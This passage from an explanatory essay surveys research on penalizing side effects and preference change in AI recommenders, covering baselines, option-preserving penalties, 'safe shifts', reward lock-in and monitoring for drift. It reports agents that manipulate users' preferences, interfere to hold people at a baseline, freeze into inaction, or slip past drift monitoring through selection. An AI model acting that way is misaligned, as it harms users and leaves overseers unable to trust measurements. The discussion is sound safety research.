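Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty for the broken vase applies when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. From then on, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, if a recommender suggested a hostile discussion group and the user joined, the default outcome would be that the user's views harden, and the recommender would have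 no reason to suggest anything else.

Researchers haven't settled on a baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) sets aside the starting-state baseline because it would make the world stagnate, and describes the offsetting problem with the inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes doing nothing.

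It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road crashes if it does nothing. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. For a recommender, doing nothing could mean showing an empty page, the newest posts first or a random selection, and each would affect the user differently over a year.

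### Preserving options

These penalties need a measure of distance as well as a baseline. Counting every difference between two worlds would penalize the agent for trivial changes, so researchers who study side effects compare what the agent could still do in each.

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, such as putting flowers in a vase it might otherwise have broken. By itself, this reward makes an agent take food away from someone who is about to eat it, since any future task involving the food would become impossible once the food is eaten. They therefore give the full reward for a future task if the agent can do it at least as well as it could have after following a default policy. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without chance events. In the sushi world, a neural-network version of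 the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the default policy and 0.05 times with it.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalize any change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

$$\text{score}(a) = r(a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\Big(|q_1(a) - q_1(0)| + \dots + |q_n(a) - q_n(0)|\Big).$$

Here r(a) is the task reward for action a, and 0 stands for doing nothing. The designers supply n auxiliary reward functions, and q<sub>i</sub>(a) is the most the agent could earn under the i-th after taking action a. In tests in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can easily destroy patterns of green cells while working on something else, a single auxiliary reward learned from random exploration was enough to reduce side effects. In the task with the most random change, the agent earned 11% more reward than an unpenalized agent and caused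 61% fewer side effects. In another task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects.

A simpler agent in the same experiments was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value. It avoided side effects well in static environments, but in the task with random changes, it wandered around and usually earned no reward. Penalizing a recommender whenever a user's tastes differ from their initial ones could cause a similar problem, because people's tastes often change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

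As Turner and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, λ, their agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the weight while the agent runs, with guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. For a recommender, someone would still have to decide which changes in a person are undesirable.

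Neither measure was designed to detect changes inside people. Suppose a calm user becomes angry but clicks just as often and is just as easy to please, though with different posts. The recommender could still achieve every goal it might have as well as before, so a penalty on lost options would be close to zero.

### Estimating how people would change

The closest anyone has come to penalizing preference change itself is a 2022 simulation study by Carroll and colleagues. They wanted a method that could work on real platforms' records, which contain what people saw and chose but not what they preferred.

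1. *Learn.* Train a neural network on past choices. The network has to predict each choice by way of an estimate of the user's current preferences, combined with an assumed rule for how people choose given their preferences.
2. *Simulate.* Let the network stand in for users, show it the posts that a new recommender would pick, and record how the estimated preferences move.
3. *Compare.* Measure how far they move from changes that the designers are willing to trust, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts".
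4. *Train.* Penalize the recommender for the difference.

Safe shifts are preference changes listed as probably harmless, without trying to say which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues used two. In one, the user keeps their starting preferences. In the other, preferences develop as they would under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The researchers would have preferred to know how people would change if they could see and consider all existing content, but nobody can collect such data.

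Write x<sub>t</sub> for the item that the user picks at step t, u<sub>t</sub> for the user's actual preferences, and u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> for the preferences under a safe shift. The distance is the engagement the items really get, minus what the same items would get under the safe preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big].$$

Let E be the actual engagement, E₀ the engagement under the starting preferences and E<sub>R</sub> the engagement under the preferences that random recommendations would produce. Charging a third of each distance gives

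$$E - \tfrac{1}{3}(E - E_0) - \tfrac{1}{3}(E - E_R) = \tfrac{1}{3}(E + E_0 + E_R).$$

The experiments weighted the three terms equally, so they used this objective up to a constant factor. Two of the terms score the recommender's choices using preferences it didn't shape, much as a path-specific objective does with a fixed-state or policy baseline. The penalty therefore already includes some indifference. But E still rewards the recommender for engagement gained by changing people, and because people's real preferences affect which items they pick, E₀ rewards it for keeping those preferences near where they began.

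The table gives the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Under starting preferences | Under preferences from random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
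| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but people with the users' original preferences would have got nothing from its choices. With the penalty, it chose items that suited those original preferences well, and the users' preferences stayed closer to both safe shifts.

The higher sum is weak evidence, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it. The experiment does show that a recommender can learn to keep preferences near a chosen baseline, but actual engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

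The measure D can also be negative, which earns the recommender a bonus. For the penalized long-term recommender, the distance from the starting preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. D also covers only the items that users picked, so if someone loses all interest in a subject that the recommender never shows, D doesn't measure that loss.

A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders on such a model, the penalized one still scored far higher than the unpenalized one by the users' true preferences, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17, more than doubling the unpenalized recommender's true value. Because the estimates were in the right order, a platform could use them to choose between the two recommenders, but not to decide whether either is safe.

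### Whose preferences should the baseline protect?

The baselines so far compare a person with an earlier self or with a version the agent didn't influence, and neither is always the better judge. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formally model this difficulty by making the reward function part of the state of the world, so an action can change both a person's circumstances and how the person evaluates them. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

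Suppose conspiracy content converted Bob, and he came to love it, before the system first recorded his preferences. A system that scores itself by those recorded preferences will keep showing him conspiracies, although he would return to his earlier views if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline has this problem, and penalizing distance from those same recorded preferences would add an incentive to stop him from changing his mind.

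They also describe a milder case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie approves of at the outset, including some unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot keeps optimizing for those first judgements, it will encourage the habits, even if he was bound to question them later.

The mathematics doesn't determine which changes to protect. The numbers for Bob would equally fit a child who hates practising the violin and grows up to love it, and many people would then favour the later self's preferences. A penalty on distance is the same in both cases. It also penalizes the chatbot as much for helping Charlie to question his habits as for making them worse.

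Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that take changing preferences into account. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that only inaction was optimal in many settings. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences. Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that inaction always passes this test, so using it would probably lead to inaction most of the time.

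Kanwal and Tran think that designers should govern an AI system's influence on preferences, since they can't prevent it and some of it is good. Schools and public-health campaigns also set out to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran propose hard limits instead of a penalty, so that no number of clicks can justify exceeding them. One limits how much conflict a system may cause between a person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments. Another limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.

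Both limits address something that distance leaves out, but a thorough conversion could satisfy them. Once converted, Bob approves of the change in hindsight, and he may feel no conflict either if his identity has changed along with his tastes. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch but no experiment, and they acknowledge that a system can't observe a person's preferences and would have to infer them from behaviour and language.

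### Indifference, a penalty or both

| | What designers need to know about people | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | How preferences would develop under the baseline, and what people with those preferences would click on | Changing people in order to gain from the change | Allows any side effect, however large, for a small gain elsewhere |
| Penalty on the ordinary score | How each action really changes people, how they would have changed otherwise, and what a unit of change is worth | Changes that earn less than they cost, whatever the motive | Allows changes that earn enough, and gives the agent a reason to hold people at the baseline |
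| Both | All of the above | Gaining clicks from changed preferences, and side effects that earn less than they cost | Still gives the agent a reason to hold people at the baseline |

Indifference requires the least knowledge. An agent with a fixed-state baseline needs a record of the user's preferences and a model of what a user with those preferences would click on, but it doesn't need to predict how its posts will change anyone. A penalty depends on that prediction, so if the prediction is too low, some of the change the agent causes goes unpenalized.

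If designers do use a penalty, there is a strong case for adding it to a path-specific score. The penalty then doesn't have to grow as the agent gets better at getting clicks from users it has changed. Setting the penalty wrong also does less damage. If it is half as large as it should be, the path-specific score still removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later clicks, whereas an agent with an ordinary score would regain that incentive.

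Like a penalty alone, though, the combination still leads the agent to hide the friend's post whenever the penalty for showing it would outweigh the lost clicks. Adding the penalty reduces unintended preference change but introduces deliberate interference, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how stable the preferences are. If they rarely shift unless someone tries to shift them, the penalty prevents little and gives the agent a new reason to interfere. If ordinary recommendations shift them a great deal, as on the simulated news site, the unintended changes may do more harm than the interference.

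Whether to penalize change may also depend on the kind of preference. Most people would object to software that tried to keep their politics where they were last year. They might object less if it tried to stop a taste for gambling from growing, because that change is easier to recognize as harmful. But designers who treat the two differently are ranking preferences after all, and could write the ranking into the reward directly.

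### Watching for drift

Designers can also measure preference change without including it in the agent's score. This gives the agent no added incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, and a person decides what to do about a large shift. Carroll and colleagues suggest using their estimates this way before a company releases a recommender, to flag for closer study any shifts that differ a lot from the safe ones.

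After release, a platform could give a random group of users a simpler feed and regularly survey both them and a group who kept the usual feed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations with a conventional test, it would need to survey about 17,400 users in each group. A large platform could do this, but a small one could detect only larger differences. Neither would learn much about the few users whom a feed affects most.

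Monitoring can become a penalty without anyone intending it. If engineers discard every version of the recommender that sets off the alarm, they select for versions that keep the measurement low, much as Krueger and colleagues' procedure selected for recommenders with predictable users. A version they keep may change people less, change them in ways the survey doesn't cover, or keep them as they are by hiding posts from their friends. To tell these apart, the engineers would need measurements that they don't use to choose between versions.

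### Optimizing less

In the earlier catalogue of 1,000 posts, where clicks and political push had a correlation of 0.3, picking the most clickable post 100 times moved users by about 97 standard deviations. One response is to make the agent search less hard, as in *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent picks at random from its best actions instead of always taking the top one.

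If the recommender picked at random from the most clickable tenth of the catalogue, its average choice would be about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in clicks, down from 3.24. The drift over 100 choices would fall to about 53. This method requires no knowledge of how posts change people. But the clicks above average and the drift both fall by 46%, because the method treats posts that change people the same as posts that don't. Krakovna and colleagues similarly object that an agent that samples from its best actions will still sometimes take a harmful one.

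A penalty could do much better here if the designers knew each post's push. Suppose they subtracted 0.3 standard deviations of clicks from a post's score for each standard deviation of push towards the view, and added the same amount for each standard deviation of push away from it. The score would then be uncorrelated with the push, so the best-scoring post would push users in neither direction on average. Its clicks would be about 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, less than 5% below the original 3.24.

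In this example, designers who knew how each post changes people could therefore remove the systematic drift and keep almost all of the recommender's advantage. Without that knowledge, they would have to give up nearly half of the advantage to remove about half of the drift. To get it, they would have to measure how every post changes people separately from how popular it is. A platform's records mostly show what people clicked on, and even the largest field experiments have had trouble measuring the effect of a whole feed.
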